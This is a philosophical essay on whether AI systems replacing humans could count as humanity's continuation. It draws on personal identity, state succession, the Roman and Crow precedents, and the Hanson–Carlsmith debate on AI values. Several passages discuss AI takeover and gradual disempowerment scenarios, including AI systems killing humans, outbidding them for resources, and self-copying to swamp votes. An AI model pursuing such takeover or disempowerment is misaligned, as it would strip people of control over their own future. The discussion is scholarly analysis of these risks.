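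In Parfit's Combined Spectrum, surgeons change a person's body and mind together, by 1 per cent, then 2 per cent, and so on, until the person on the table has the body and mind of Greta Garbo. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Parfit as saying it "could not be clearer" that this person would not be him. According to Pomona College's *Parfit's combined spectrum*, he was arguing against Bernard Williams's claim that questions about personal identity must have determinate answers. The answers are clear at both ends of the spectrum, but there may be none in the middle.

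We can construct a combined spectrum for humanity by supposing that people are replaced one at a time by the mining robots from the discussion of making, which can only dig up metal and build more robots. No single replacement ends humanity, so by the gradual replacement argument the whole series wouldn't either, and humanity would survive as a planet of mining robots. It plainly wouldn't. The reasoning is the same whatever the newcomers are like, so the argument can't show that AI systems would continue us either.

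The gradual replacement argument also works in reverse. A planet of mining robots is not humanity, and replacing one robot with a human being would not make it humanity. By the same reasoning, eight billion replacements would not either, which would mean that humanity doesn't exist today.

A gradual succession might still be a continuation of humanity, but taking small steps doesn't prove that it is. Its supporters have to explain what the newcomers are like and how they join us.

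### Repairs and rivals

Grey squirrels came to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century and have since taken over most of the English woods where red squirrels used to live. The change took generations, the two kinds lived side by side, and no single death marked the end of the reds in a wood. Yet nobody thinks the reds carried on as greys, because the greys were a second population growing beside the first. The reds' share fell gradually, as the share of old planks does in Theseus's ship, but each new plank becomes part of a working ship, fastened to old planks and doing the job of the one it replaced.

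The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a replacement of the second sort, which he calls gradual uploading. It resembles Moravec's operation but replaces one neuron at a time. A tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns how it responds to its neighbours and then takes its place, and this is repeated until the whole brain is artificial. Each new part interacts with its neighbours exactly as the old one did, so the patient goes on talking and behaving as she would have anyway.

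Chalmers considers what might happen to a person's consciousness as her neurons are gradually replaced. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have to extinguish it. If it faded, she might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that she would most probably stay fully conscious throughout.

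Chalmers also thinks she would survive. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent of her brain each month for a hundred months, it would be odd to say she died in any particular month. He recognises that this is a sorites argument and that a critic could say she survives to a smaller and smaller degree. But he has a further reason, which does not apply to the mining robots, in that a single stream of consciousness would run through the whole process.

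It is less clear whether the speed of replacement matters. Chalmers sees no difference in principle between replacement over years and over hours, and he leans towards thinking that a person could survive even an instant replacement. Wiley and Koene argue more firmly that gradual and instant replacement must have the same result, because any difference would require either an arbitrary speed limit or a range of speeds at which the person partly survives.

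Weber replies that we already treat ordinary objects differently depending on how their parts are replaced. A car with new brakes is the same car, but if the garage scraps every part overnight and builds the same model from new ones, the owner gets a different car. An object persists when its own earlier states bring about its later ones, and the speed of replacement is only a sign of whether this happens. A new part belongs to the object in this sense only after the old parts have had time to incorporate it.

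He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If we replace one part per unit of time, then after ten units, old parts make up 97 of the 100 that produce the object's next state. At five parts per unit the figure is 85, and at ten it is 70. If we replace all 100 at once, the old parts contribute nothing.

Hospitals work in much the same way. A new nurse spends months beside experienced colleagues, who correct her and learn to rely on her, and in time she trains others. After forty years nobody from the original staff is left, but it is the same hospital. If the owners replaced the whole staff with strangers over a weekend, it would be more natural to say that a new hospital had opened in the old building.

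Births repair a population in this way, so the evolved case meets the overlap criterion as long as each generation raises the next. The strangers fail it because they arrive after we have gone. Whether the trained case meets it depends on how the AI systems and humans interact, which the description leaves open. If the AI systems work and argue with people for generations, and each side changes the other's mind, they are more like the new nurses. If they deal mainly with one another while humans dwindle somewhere else, they are more like the grey squirrels, even if they are gentle.

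### Which kind is AI adoption?

People could lose control of the world without any AI system trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how firms might replace workers with cheaper AI systems, governments might replace officials and soldiers, and many people might turn to AI for friendship. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, and anyone who refuses falls behind competitors. In the worst case, AI systems eventually outbid humans for land and energy, and humanity may die out.

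Replacing an accountant with an AI system resembles repair in that the system deals with the same clients and tax office, but the accountant also spends her wages, votes, and might refuse to hide a fraud. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people in these ways. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A government has strong reasons to keep people content if it needs their taxes and relies on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have fewer such reasons, as some governments funded by oil revenue do today.

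The AI system therefore replaces only the accountant's paid work, whereas Chalmers's artificial neuron does everything for its neighbouring neurons that the old neuron did.

The displaced people also live on, like the planks that Hobbes imagined someone keeping. Institutions matter to us mostly because of what they do for people, so it makes more sense to identify humanity with people than with its economy and institutions. The AI systems are then a second population growing beside humanity, rather than new planks in a ship under repair.

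In the milder version of the scenario, humans stay comfortable but lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists do remarkable work with modern tools but which are now marginal within modern states. Those cultures have not ended, and the society around them is not a continuation of them. Similarly, humanity could lose its influence long before it ended, and the AI systems that gained that influence would not become a continuation of humanity by doing so.

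Whether AI systems join human society or develop alongside it also depends on what people do before the systems are ready. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon make unnecessary. AI systems would then have fewer experienced people to learn from and work with. For example, a hospital that stopped training nurses because it expected robots to replace them might have few experienced nurses left to teach the robots.

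### A century of turnover

A simple model shows how much slowness preserves by itself. Suppose that a population stays the same size, and that newcomers replace 5 per cent of its members each year. Let S be the share of the original culture that the average member holds, and let q be the fraction of what current members hold that a newcomer learns. After one year the share is

0.95S + 0.05qS.

If newcomers learn 90 per cent of what the current members hold, q is 0.9 and the share falls by half a per cent a year, because 0.95 + 0.045 = 0.995. After a century the share is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61 per cent. If newcomers learn nothing, it is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent.

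| Replacement | What newcomers learn | Share left after a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 90% | 61% |
| 5% a year | Nothing | 0.6% |
| 1% a year | Nothing | 37% |
| Everyone once | 90% | 90% |

If newcomers learn none of the existing culture, replacing the population more slowly only delays the loss of that culture. At a replacement rate of 1 per cent a year, 37 per cent of it remains after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries.

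In the last row of the table, every member teaches a successor and then the whole population retires on the same day. This abrupt change preserves more of the culture than a century of gradual replacement does, because it happens only once. At 5 per cent a year, the gradual population replaces itself about five times in a century and loses roughly a tenth of its culture each time. Over the first full turnover, which takes twenty years, it also keeps about 90 per cent. Overlap therefore preserves a culture only if newcomers use it to learn. In the severed case they never do, so slower replacement would not help.

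If every newcomer instead learned 90 per cent of the original culture from an archive, the average share would never fall below 90 per cent.

The model is crude because it gives a lullaby the same weight as a legal code. It also tracks the average member, so it understates how much a population keeps when its members forget different things.

### Time to object

Gradual replacement might also give people time to notice mistakes. A hospital that trains its nurses badly can find this out from the first few and change the training. But some errors would never show. If consciousness did fade during Chalmers's procedure, the patient would go on reporting that she felt fine, and the surgeons would see no reason to stop.

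People also need the power to correct the mistakes they notice. According to Kulveit and colleagues, gradual disempowerment could weaken the usual ways of doing this, because strikes and protests have less effect on a system that doesn't need the strikers. They add that societies usually build up resistance to harmful ideas slowly, as they did with spam and online propaganda. AI systems might produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people could learn to recognise them.

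Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios understate how people would react. In them, feedback only makes things worse, and society drifts towards disaster with little conflict or organised opposition. He expects people to act on what they believe AI will do, just as customers who believe a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. If he is right, a succession that began gradually might stop, reverse or turn violent.

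The criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to win over governments and the public. The two views may both be right at different times. Opposition is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people, so a slow change could give us decades to object while making our objections less effective each year.

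Gradual change might also allow each generation to approve of the next. One online essay against AI succession accepts very gradual improvement of humanity on roughly this condition, and compares such improvement to our evolution from apes. It contrasts this with a scenario in which apes breed llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet.

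Most people will feel the difference between the two stories, but approval doesn't explain it. No ape endorsed the evolution of humans. At most, ape mothers accepted their own infants, which were hardly different from themselves. We descend from those infants through an unbroken series of parents raising their young, whereas the llamas were a separate population from the start. If the apes had admired the llamas and agreed to be sterilised, the llamas would have had a better right to the planet, but they would still have been a separate population. Consent can make an ending more acceptable without making it a continuation, as in the peaceful petering out of humanity that Shiller imagines.

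Approval at each step also has some of the weakness of the argument from small steps. Every generation might approve of the next even though the first would have been horrified by the last. Approval also counts for less if the successors produce it. A generation that gets its news, its entertainment and much of its friendship from AI systems may well be glad to hand more power over to them. Children pick up their parents' views in a similar way, and we don't dismiss those views for that reason alone. But we would have more reason to trust this generation's approval if its members had heard the case against handing over more power and could have refused without losing their livelihoods.

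## How peoples, states and civilizations persist

Cities, peoples and states regularly outlive all their members. People have argued since antiquity about which changes such groups can survive, often because someone wanted to escape a debt, punish an old crime or keep a seat on a council. Humanity also outlives its members, so these arguments are the nearest precedents for deciding whether a successor population would be a continuation of it.

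### The constitution and the people

Greek citizens who had overthrown a tyrant sometimes refused to honour his contracts, arguing that the tyrant had made them and the city had not. This led Aristotle, in *Politics*, to ask when a city is still the same city. He thought it superficial to consider only the place and its inhabitants. Perhaps citizens remain one people as they die and are born, as a river remains one river. But he held that a city is a partnership in a constitution, meaning the arrangement of its offices, above all the highest. If the constitution changes, the city is no longer the same, just as a tragic chorus differs from a comic one even if the same people sing in both. He concluded that whether a city is the same depends chiefly on its constitution, "whether the inhabitants are the same or entirely different".

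A supporter of AI succession could cite that last clause. If AI systems came to fill every office and kept the old laws, theirs would be the same state under Aristotle's rule, even after the last human had died. But under this rule states also end too easily. Since 1789 France has been a kingdom, an empire and a republic, each more than once, and hardly anyone thinks a new France began each time. Aristotle could reply that the French people continued while their state changed. He also separates the question of whether a state is the same from whether a city with a new constitution must pay its old debts.

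The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1625) argued in *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease* that when a republic becomes a monarchy, it still owes what it had borrowed, because the same people hold the same rights and now exercise them through a king. He held that the Romans were one people under kings, consuls and emperors.

Aristotle's view hardly applies to humanity, which has never had a constitution. The United Nations is an association of states, and humanity existed before it and could easily outlast it.

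### One body with changing members

In *De Sera Numinis Vindicta*, Plutarch explains why the gods might justly punish a city for crimes its citizens' ancestors committed. He describes a city as "a kind of entire thing and continued body", and compares someone who treats it as a new city in each period to a debtor who says he owes nothing because he has since become another man. Plutarch thinks cities change less than people do. A traveller who returns to Athens after thirty years will find its manners and amusements much the same, but may not recognise an old friend.

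Thirty years is a short time for a city, and Plutarch probably wouldn't recognize Athens today. A better test is the condition he mentions in passing, that a city remains one city as long as the community that binds it together stays united.

Grotius wrote that a people consists of separate members who follow one another and take the places of the dead, and that it can last a thousand years or more. A Roman named Piso had complained that the Athenians of his day were a mixture of nations and not real Athenians. Grotius replied that mixture might lower a people's dignity but could not end its existence. He thought emigration didn't end a people either. A people ends only if all its members die or if it loses the form and spirit that hold it together. His example of the second was Capua, where the Romans let the inhabitants stay but abolished their senate, council and magistrates, and sent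 a prefect to govern them. Grotius thought the inhabitants were then a multitude of individuals and no longer a people.

By Grotius's standard, humans who lived comfortably under AI rule with no say in their own affairs would have stopped being a people. But Poland had no state between 1795 and 1918, and the Poles remained a people. Grotius was asking who holds public rights, and losing public institutions may settle that question. That doesn't mean a population without them has ended, especially one like humanity, which never had common institutions.

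Plutarch's argument also contains an objection to treating AI systems as our heirs. He says a child keeps part of its parent, whereas a piece of workmanship is separate from the craftsman. When the Athenians melted down a statue of the Macedonian ruler Cassander, they destroyed something that had nothing of Cassander in it, while his descendants retained the part of him by which they lived and reasoned. The objection is fair for statues, but a system that has learned to reason from human writing has taken in more from its makers than a statue has, so the contrast between having a child and making an object is less clear for AI.

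### Memory and consent

In 1871 Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, and defenders of the annexation pointed out that most Alsatians spoke a German dialect. In *What is a Nation?*, a lecture given in Paris in 1882, the French historian Ernest Renan argues that race, language, religion, common interests and geography are not enough to make a nation. Switzerland has several languages but is one nation, and a shared language has not made the English and the Americans one. Renan concludes that a nation rests on a shared legacy of memories and on its members' present wish to continue a common life. He calls a nation's existence "a daily plebiscite" and says the inhabitants of a disputed province should decide which nation it belongs to.

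AI systems trained on the human record would have many of our memories, and they might also say that they wished to carry on our common life. But their developers could have trained them to say so, and a plebiscite means little if someone has chosen the voters' answers in advance. A vote also needs a list of voters. It was clear who lived in Alsace, but if AI systems and humans voted on whether the AI systems belonged to humanity, they would first have to agree on whose votes counted.

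Renan thought that nations also depend on forgetting. He says that unity usually begins in violence, and that every French citizen has to have forgotten the massacre of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572. The Franks conquered France and gave it their name, although they were only a tiny minority of its people. They adopted the religion of the conquered, married local women, and within a few generations spoke the local language.

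The AI systems in the takeover case would not become our continuation in the same way by forgetting how their rule began. The French could forget because the descendants of both sides were living together as one people. After the takeover, the defeated side would have no descendants, so the AI systems would be forgetting the killings on behalf of the people they had killed.

Other theories of nationality combine several conditions. In *On Nationality* (1995), the political philosopher David Miller describes a nation as a community whose members believe they belong together and owe one another something. The community extends through history, acts together, has a homeland and differs from its neighbours in its public culture. This definition explains why a nation in exile can survive the loss of its territory, since it still meets the other conditions, but it doesn't set how many conditions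 can fail before the nation ends. Humanity meets the conditions poorly because, although it has a history and a home planet, it rarely acts together and has no neighbours with a different public culture.

### Two seats at the United Nations

International lawyers distinguish a continuing state from a successor state. A continuing state is the same legal person as before, even if it has lost land and people, so it keeps its treaties, debts and memberships. A successor state is a new legal person that has taken over responsibility for some territory from another state. It may inherit certain rights and duties, but it has to apply to join the United Nations. "Successor state" is therefore a narrower term than "successor population", which covers both continuation and replacement.

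When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia had about three quarters of its territory and half its population. The UN's lawyers had advised the organisation, in a memo quoted by Inter Press Service (2022), that it would have to work from whatever the Soviet republics agreed among themselves. Eleven of them, including Russia, met at Alma-Ata and supported Russia's claim to the Soviet seat. On 24 December President Boris Yeltsin told the Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the Soviet membership, including its permanent place on the Security Council. Van de Riet (2023), in *No, Russia Can (Still) Not be Removed From the UN Security Council*, compares this with the partition of India in 1947, after which India stayed a member and Pakistan had to apply. Van de Riet adds that the Secretary-General circulated Yeltsin's letter and no member objected. Three days after the letter,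 security guards raised the Russian flag at the UN without ceremony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia's Flag Makes Its Debut at United Nations* (1991).

Yugoslavia's claim to continuity, by contrast, was rejected. By April 1992, only two of its six republics remained, Serbia and Montenegro, with roughly two fifths of its land and people. They formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and declared that it continued the old state. The Arbitration Commission, a panel that advised the European Community's peace conference, concluded that the old Yugoslavia had dissolved and that none of the resulting states could claim to be its sole successor. That September, the UN Security Council stated in *Resolution 777* (1992) that the new federation "cannot continue automatically" the old state's UN membership and should apply for its own. The General Assembly agreed three days later.

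Size alone doesn't explain the two outcomes. A lawyer for Belgrade could have argued that the other republics had left Yugoslavia much as Pakistan had left India. But most of the Soviet republics had endorsed Russia's claim, whereas the republics that had left Yugoslavia disputed Belgrade's. Politics also mattered, because accepting Russia's claim kept the Security Council's permanent membership intact, while Belgrade was already under UN sanctions over the war in Bosnia. Woźnica (2025) argues that the Arbitration Commission's work can't be judged apart from its political background. Russia's legal position wasn't consistent either. Van de Riet reports the lawyer Yehuda Blum's observation that Russia first described itself as succeeding the Soviet Union and then as continuing it, which gave it a stronger claim to the seat.

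Belgrade's status then stayed unclear for eight years. The official summary of the International Court of Justice's *Legality of Use of Force (Serbia and Montenegro v. Belgium)* (2004) lists three positions inside the United Nations. The Security Council and the General Assembly wanted a new application, Belgrade insisted that it was already a member, and the UN's staff, without a ruling, carried on as before. In October 2000, after Slobodan Milošević fell from power, Belgrade applied, and the UN admitted it on 1 November.

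The delay affected the cases that Belgrade had brought in April 1999 against Belgium and nine other NATO members over the bombing of Yugoslavia. In 2004 the court ruled that it could not hear them because Yugoslavia had not been a UN member when it sued. The judges said that the admission in 2000 had clarified a situation that had been "amorphous" until then. Parfit, who compared persons with nations, would probably say that whether the two Yugoslavias were one state is an empty question. But the answer still decided whether Yugoslavia could have its case heard, because the law gives a continuing state rights that it does not give a new one.

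Recognition by other states played a large part in both cases, but lawyers disagree about what recognition does. The Council of Europe (1998) outlines two theories. On the declaratory theory, recognition only acknowledges an established fact. On the constitutive theory, recognition makes a new state a member of the community of states. Governments don't always take consistent positions. In 2022 Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention, which the Soviet Union had ratified but Russia never had. Van de Riet points out that the case therefore depended on Russia being the continuing state, yet later that year Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia had never really been a member of the Security Council.

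### Romans who spoke Greek

The western half of the Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century, while the eastern half lasted until the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453. By then it had lost most of what Cicero would have thought of as Roman. The emperors had adopted Christianity in the fourth century and suppressed the old cults. Greek, which most educated easterners had always used, replaced Latin in law and administration during the sixth and seventh centuries. In the eighth century the emperors lost control of Rome. Yet their subjects kept calling themselves Romans, and lived under Roman law and an emperor whose office went back to Augustus. Scholars made "Byzantine" the usual name for the empire only after it had fallen.

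The Romans' religion and language of government changed at different times, and their public offices lasted through both changes. Each generation also brought up the next, as Patten's account of cultural continuation requires.

Few of these later Romans descended from the people of ancient Rome. Most of their ancestors were Greeks, Syrians and Anatolians, many of whom became citizens only in 212, when the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire. The descendants of these new citizens still called themselves Romans centuries after the empire had lost the city of Rome. This is a strong precedent for the trained case, although the people Rome admitted were human and had already lived under its rule for generations.

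The eastern Romans remained Romans even though outsiders often refused to recognise them as such. After the pope crowned Charlemagne emperor in 800, western courts increasingly called the ruler in Constantinople "emperor of the Greeks", which he took as an insult. Claiming continuity was also not enough to establish it. Sultan Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople, took the title of Caesar of Rome. He held the capital and ruled many of its people, but few historians count his empire as the Roman one, because he governed through Ottoman institutions and the Romans became his subjects.

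### After the buffalo

The Crow lost their old way of life much more abruptly. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes how this nation of hunters and warriors moved onto a reservation in Montana in the 1880s. The buffalo had almost vanished, and the American government had ended war between tribes. Late in life their chief, Plenty Coups, told his story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but would say little about the years after the buffalo went away, because "after this nothing happened."

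Lear asks what it would mean to take these words literally. In battle, a Crow warrior might plant his coup-stick in the ground to show that he would not retreat past it. Once there were no more battles, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but he could no longer perform that act of courage. Lear argues that even cooking a meal, once part of preparing to hunt or fight, became just a way to stay alive. People still did things, but nothing they did counted any longer in the terms by which the Crow had judged a life.

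As a boy, Plenty Coups dreamed that the buffalo disappeared and that a storm blew down every tree in a forest except one. That tree was the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took the dream as advice on how to survive. The Crow allied themselves with the United States, kept some of their land, and later sent their children to school at Plenty Coups's urging. Lear uses the term "radical hope" for Plenty Coups's trust that a good life would be possible for the Crow, though he could not yet say what that life would be.

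Lear bases much of his argument on a few sentences from Plenty Coups, who remained a busy politician for decades, so in the ordinary sense things kept happening. But Lear makes a good case that a people can survive even when its members can no longer do most of what used to matter to them. By about 1875, the Crow had given up their Sun Dance, a prayer for victory over enemies. In 1941 they adopted the Shoshone version, and although a historian could reasonably call that ceremony borrowed, the people dancing it were still the Crow.

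Successors to humanity might likewise live by ideas we couldn't understand and still continue us. But the Crow had the advantage that people who had known the old life could judge whether the new one was still theirs. If the only members left never knew the old life, nobody can make that judgement.

### Tests of blood

Rules of descent offer a simpler way to decide who belongs. Aristotle reports that cities in practice defined a citizen as the child of two citizens, and that some wanted to go back two or three generations further. Cities relaxed the rule when they were short of people, accepting anyone with a citizen mother, and required two citizen parents again when numbers recovered. The rule also can't cover a city's founders, who had no citizen parents. The same problem arises if being human requires human parents, since the earliest humans had no human parents.

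Governments have used such tests to expel people who already belonged. In 1935 Nazi Germany took citizenship away from Jews and defined a Jew mainly by the number of Jewish grandparents. The law was supposedly about blood, but officials had no biological test, so they relied on religious records and counted a grandparent as Jewish if he or she had belonged to a Jewish congregation. The law excluded people who had thought of themselves as German all their lives. Renan had warned half a century earlier that others would one day use race against anyone who based politics on it.

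A state's claim to continuity can exclude people even without much malice. In 1991 Estonia claimed to be the same republic that the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940, so it restored citizenship to prewar citizens and their descendants. Roughly a third of the country's residents had to apply for citizenship. Most of them were Russian speakers who had arrived under Soviet rule, or their children.

This history is a good reason to distrust ancestry as a test of who belongs. It doesn't show that AI systems belong, because the people these rules excluded already lived as their neighbours did, which may not be true of AI systems.

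### Nobody outside to ask

While humans are alive, they could treat AI systems much as states treat newcomers. Parliaments could write rules of admission, courts could hear disputes about them, and existing citizens could accept or reject the result. But recognition would have to be based on something real about the systems. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot, and hardly anyone concluded that the robot had become one of the Saudi people.

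Other states accepted Russia's claim to continue the Soviet Union and refused the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia's claim to continue the old Yugoslavia. Once humans were gone, a successor would have no such peers to judge its claim to continue humanity. It could only recognise itself, as Mehmed II did when he claimed the title of Roman emperor. On a constitutive theory, where recognition creates the continuity, either nothing could continue humanity or anything that claimed to would succeed, depending on whether self-recognition counts. A declaratory theory, where recognition only acknowledges existing facts, fits humanity better, but it requires us to say which facts matter, and the rival criteria disagree about that.

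The last generations of humans would be in the best position to judge whether a successor population continued humanity. Their agreement would carry some weight because, like the other Soviet republics, they would have their own claim to the inheritance. It could settle who may live in our cities and use our property, but it would not by itself make the newcomers a continuation of humanity, just as the apes' consent would not by itself make the llamas a continuation of the apes.

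### Immigrants or conquerors

Immigrants usually arrive a few at a time, live among the people already there and learn how things are done. The existing members decide whom to admit, and they keep their own rights afterwards. Conquerors set the terms themselves. They may resemble the people they conquer much more than immigrants do, as the Normans resembled the English, so the difference between conquest and admission doesn't depend on how foreign the newcomers are.

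A conquest can still merge two peoples into one. Grotius mentions that the rights of the Albans passed to the Romans when the two became one government. He leaves out that, according to Livy, Rome had first destroyed the Albans' city. But the Romans moved the Albans to Rome and gave their leading families seats in the Senate, so the Albans helped to form the people that followed, which the defeated could not do in the takeover case.

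Admission can also turn into something close to conquest. In the 1820s Mexico invited American settlers into Texas on condition that they became Mexican citizens and Catholics. The settlers soon far outnumbered the Mexicans there, and more kept coming after the government tried to stop immigration from the United States in 1830. In 1836 Texas broke away. The AI systems in the trained case might be more like the provincials whom Rome made citizens or more like the settlers in Texas, depending largely on whether people could still refuse them when it mattered.

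Copying makes the danger greater, because an AI system with a vote could make a million copies of itself before the next election, while an immigrant's newborn daughter has to wait about eighteen years to vote. People could protect themselves by restricting how often AI systems copied themselves or by giving all the copies one vote between them, but no decent country imposes such conditions on human immigrants. They could also deny AI systems the vote altogether, as Athens did with its resident foreigners. Aristotle did not count residents without a share in government as citizens, so if humans kept AI systems in that position until the last human died, none of the city's remaining inhabitants would be citizens.

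## Shared values or shared lineage

A successor population might continue humanity because of where it came from or because of what it cares about. Citizenship can depend on either one too. Many countries make immigrants swear to uphold the constitution before they can become citizens, but a child of citizens stays a citizen even if she grows up to despise it. People who argue about AI often don't distinguish lineage from values, since the successors they hope for have both.

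### Four kinds of successor

Here, a population shares our lineage if humans gave rise to it, by birth or by making it, directly or through intermediate generations. It shares our values if it cares about what we care about, though that can mean several things. The table sorts the test cases by these two features.

| | From our lineage | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Shares our values | Emulation case; trained case, if the norms people chose took hold | Stranger case |
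| Has values we would reject | Takeover case; evolved case, if our descendants have come to enjoy cruelty | Invaders from another star who despise what we care about |

The severed case doesn't fit either row neatly, because each generation inherits human feelings but has to work out for itself what to do with them.

Someone who thinks shared values are enough for continuation accepts the whole top row, and so has to say that humanity would survive in beings who had never heard of us. Someone who thinks lineage is enough accepts the left column, and has to say that machines that killed everyone would be a continuation of humanity. Someone who thinks either is enough has to accept both conclusions.

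Requiring both shared values and shared lineage leaves only the top left cell, which probably comes closest to what most people would say. But our own history is a problem for any view that requires shared values. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and much of what modern Athenians believe would have appalled him. If humanity had to keep his generation's values to continue, then it ended long ago and we replaced it.

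### Which values have to last

The problem Aristotle poses depends on what it means to share values. Two populations might share particular values, such as a hatred of slavery or a belief that families should bury their dead. They might instead share ways of revising their values, such as listening to people who suffer under a rule, or noticing when they excuse in themselves what they condemn in others. Or they might share only the capacities that make valuing possible, such as the capacity to love someone, feel ashamed or imagine that things could be better.

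Particular values are the first to change. In 1800 an English gentleman might have felt bound to fight a duel over an insult, and by 1900 hardly any would have. Ways of revising values last longer, but they change too. For example, people once consulted oracles and now hold inquiries. The capacities seem to have changed very little in three thousand years. Readers of the *Iliad* easily recognise Achilles's grief for Patroclus, even if his treatment of Hector's body disgusts them.

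A test based on capacities therefore gives the right answer about the Greeks, but it excludes very little, since torturers have the same basic capacities as the people who stop them. A test based on ways of revising values is better for many purposes, because it allows successors to disagree with us while remaining able to respond to our reasons.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, and wants them to change their values in response to good reasons rather than lock in what people happen to believe this century. If continuing humanity required holding particular values, these systems would stop qualifying as soon as they learned something important. He accepts that their conclusions might strike us as alien, and suggests a deal in which current values govern nearby space while distant regions go towards producing as much value as possible. The deal would protect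 us from their conclusions, but it also suggests that two populations can reason in similar ways and still not want to live by each other's conclusions.

Humans have never had a single set of values to pass on. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, find it far from obvious that AI systems should share human preferences. Humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, as they point out, so a successor that shared everyone's values would have to share those people's values too.

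### Hanson's charge of prejudice

Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people who fear AI because of its values forget how much human values will change.

1. Humans are culturally very plastic.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy have.
3. Technological and economic change will probably speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
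4. So our human descendants will probably soon have very different values from ours.

At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. Some of these strange descendants would then share the world with us and be more powerful than us. The forecast of a fiftyfold acceleration is the most doubtful premise, but slower change would only delay this outcome. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Hanson had already made the same complaint about David Chalmers's worries, calling such conflicts common between generations.

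Hanson asks why people fear AI systems more than future humans if both will differ from us. He answers in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that some people "other" the AIs, much as people favour their own race or nation over foreigners. Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) adds that some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, while others fear change and imagine threats in a future they know little about.

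Hanson reached this diagnosis after recording conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people. He noticed that people who felt more partial to humans also tended to expect human values to change slowly and AI systems to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring, and to give less moral weight to what an AI might experience. He thinks these correlations would be puzzling unless partiality explained them.

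A shared factual belief could explain many of these attitudes equally well. Someone who thinks that training can give a capable mind almost any goal will expect AI values to be worse than human ones, even if she doesn't dislike AIs. But that belief doesn't explain why she would also care less about AI experiences, so Hanson may be partly right.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in three steps.

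1. People worried about AI fear future AI systems much more than future humans, because they think AI systems are more likely to kill people and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So their greater fear is an arbitrary preference for their own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Carlsmith points out that some differences justify fear. If Bob enjoys murder and is about to gain a lot of power, it isn't prejudiced to fear him. The charge of prejudice against silicon also doesn't fit leading pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are generally willing to care about a conscious machine's welfare.

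Hanson supports the second step partly by arguing that AI systems will resemble us. In the Quillette essay where he calls AI systems our descendants, he says we are already giving them tendencies to value love, laughter, music, law and democracy, because we want them to share our world. He also expects law and competition to restrain them, as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AI systems will fit into the human economy to claiming that they will have human-like values. A clerk can be excellent at her job without caring about anything her employer cares about. The law may also stop protecting humans once AI systems hold most of the physical power.

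A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson on another point, arguing that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but never do because they don't think of themselves as a side. AI systems might not unite against humans either, and one that planned a revolt would risk exposure whenever it tried to recruit another. This is a good reason to doubt some takeover stories, but we can infer little from it about the AI systems' values.

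Hanson also supports the second step by arguing that future humans will be stranger than we expect. He often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that of course we are, but beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be just as glad that we had left their values alone. A better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they thought it over. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then by his own standards it would have been a mistake for him to prevent later people from abolishing it.

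Hanson can't give that answer, because he thinks reason has only modestly influenced how human values change. His view seems to imply that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after hearing all our arguments, and that we should copy their restraint anyway. It is hard to see why we should if the result would horrify us even after we fully understood it.

Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future people will value, and thinks Hanson is right to raise the issue. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson compares "value totalitarians", who would give up growth to keep control of future values, with political totalitarians, who give it up to keep control of the state. Carlsmith answers that choosing who will exist isn't the same as brainwashing them. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who loves only paperclips, and you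 divert it towards one that creates the more scrupulous Bill, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind. He concedes that current AI training doesn't create a mind from scratch in this way, so brainwashing is a more serious worry there.

An argument parallel to Hanson's charge about fear applies to continuation. If human descendants with very strange values would still continue humanity, then strange values alone don't disqualify AI systems from doing so. Anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs another reason, such as birth or how the values changed.

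Another objection is that AI systems' values would differ from ours far more than one human generation's values differ from another's. One reply to Hanson's 2012 comment argues that past generations have quarrelled over comparatively small matters, such as which god to worship and which enemies to kill, and that turning the Earth and everyone on it into computing material would be a much bigger break. A reader of *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* goes further and suggests that AI systems might have no values for us to disagree with. He imagines automated factories, to which nothing matters, still building self-driving Teslas after all the humans have gone.

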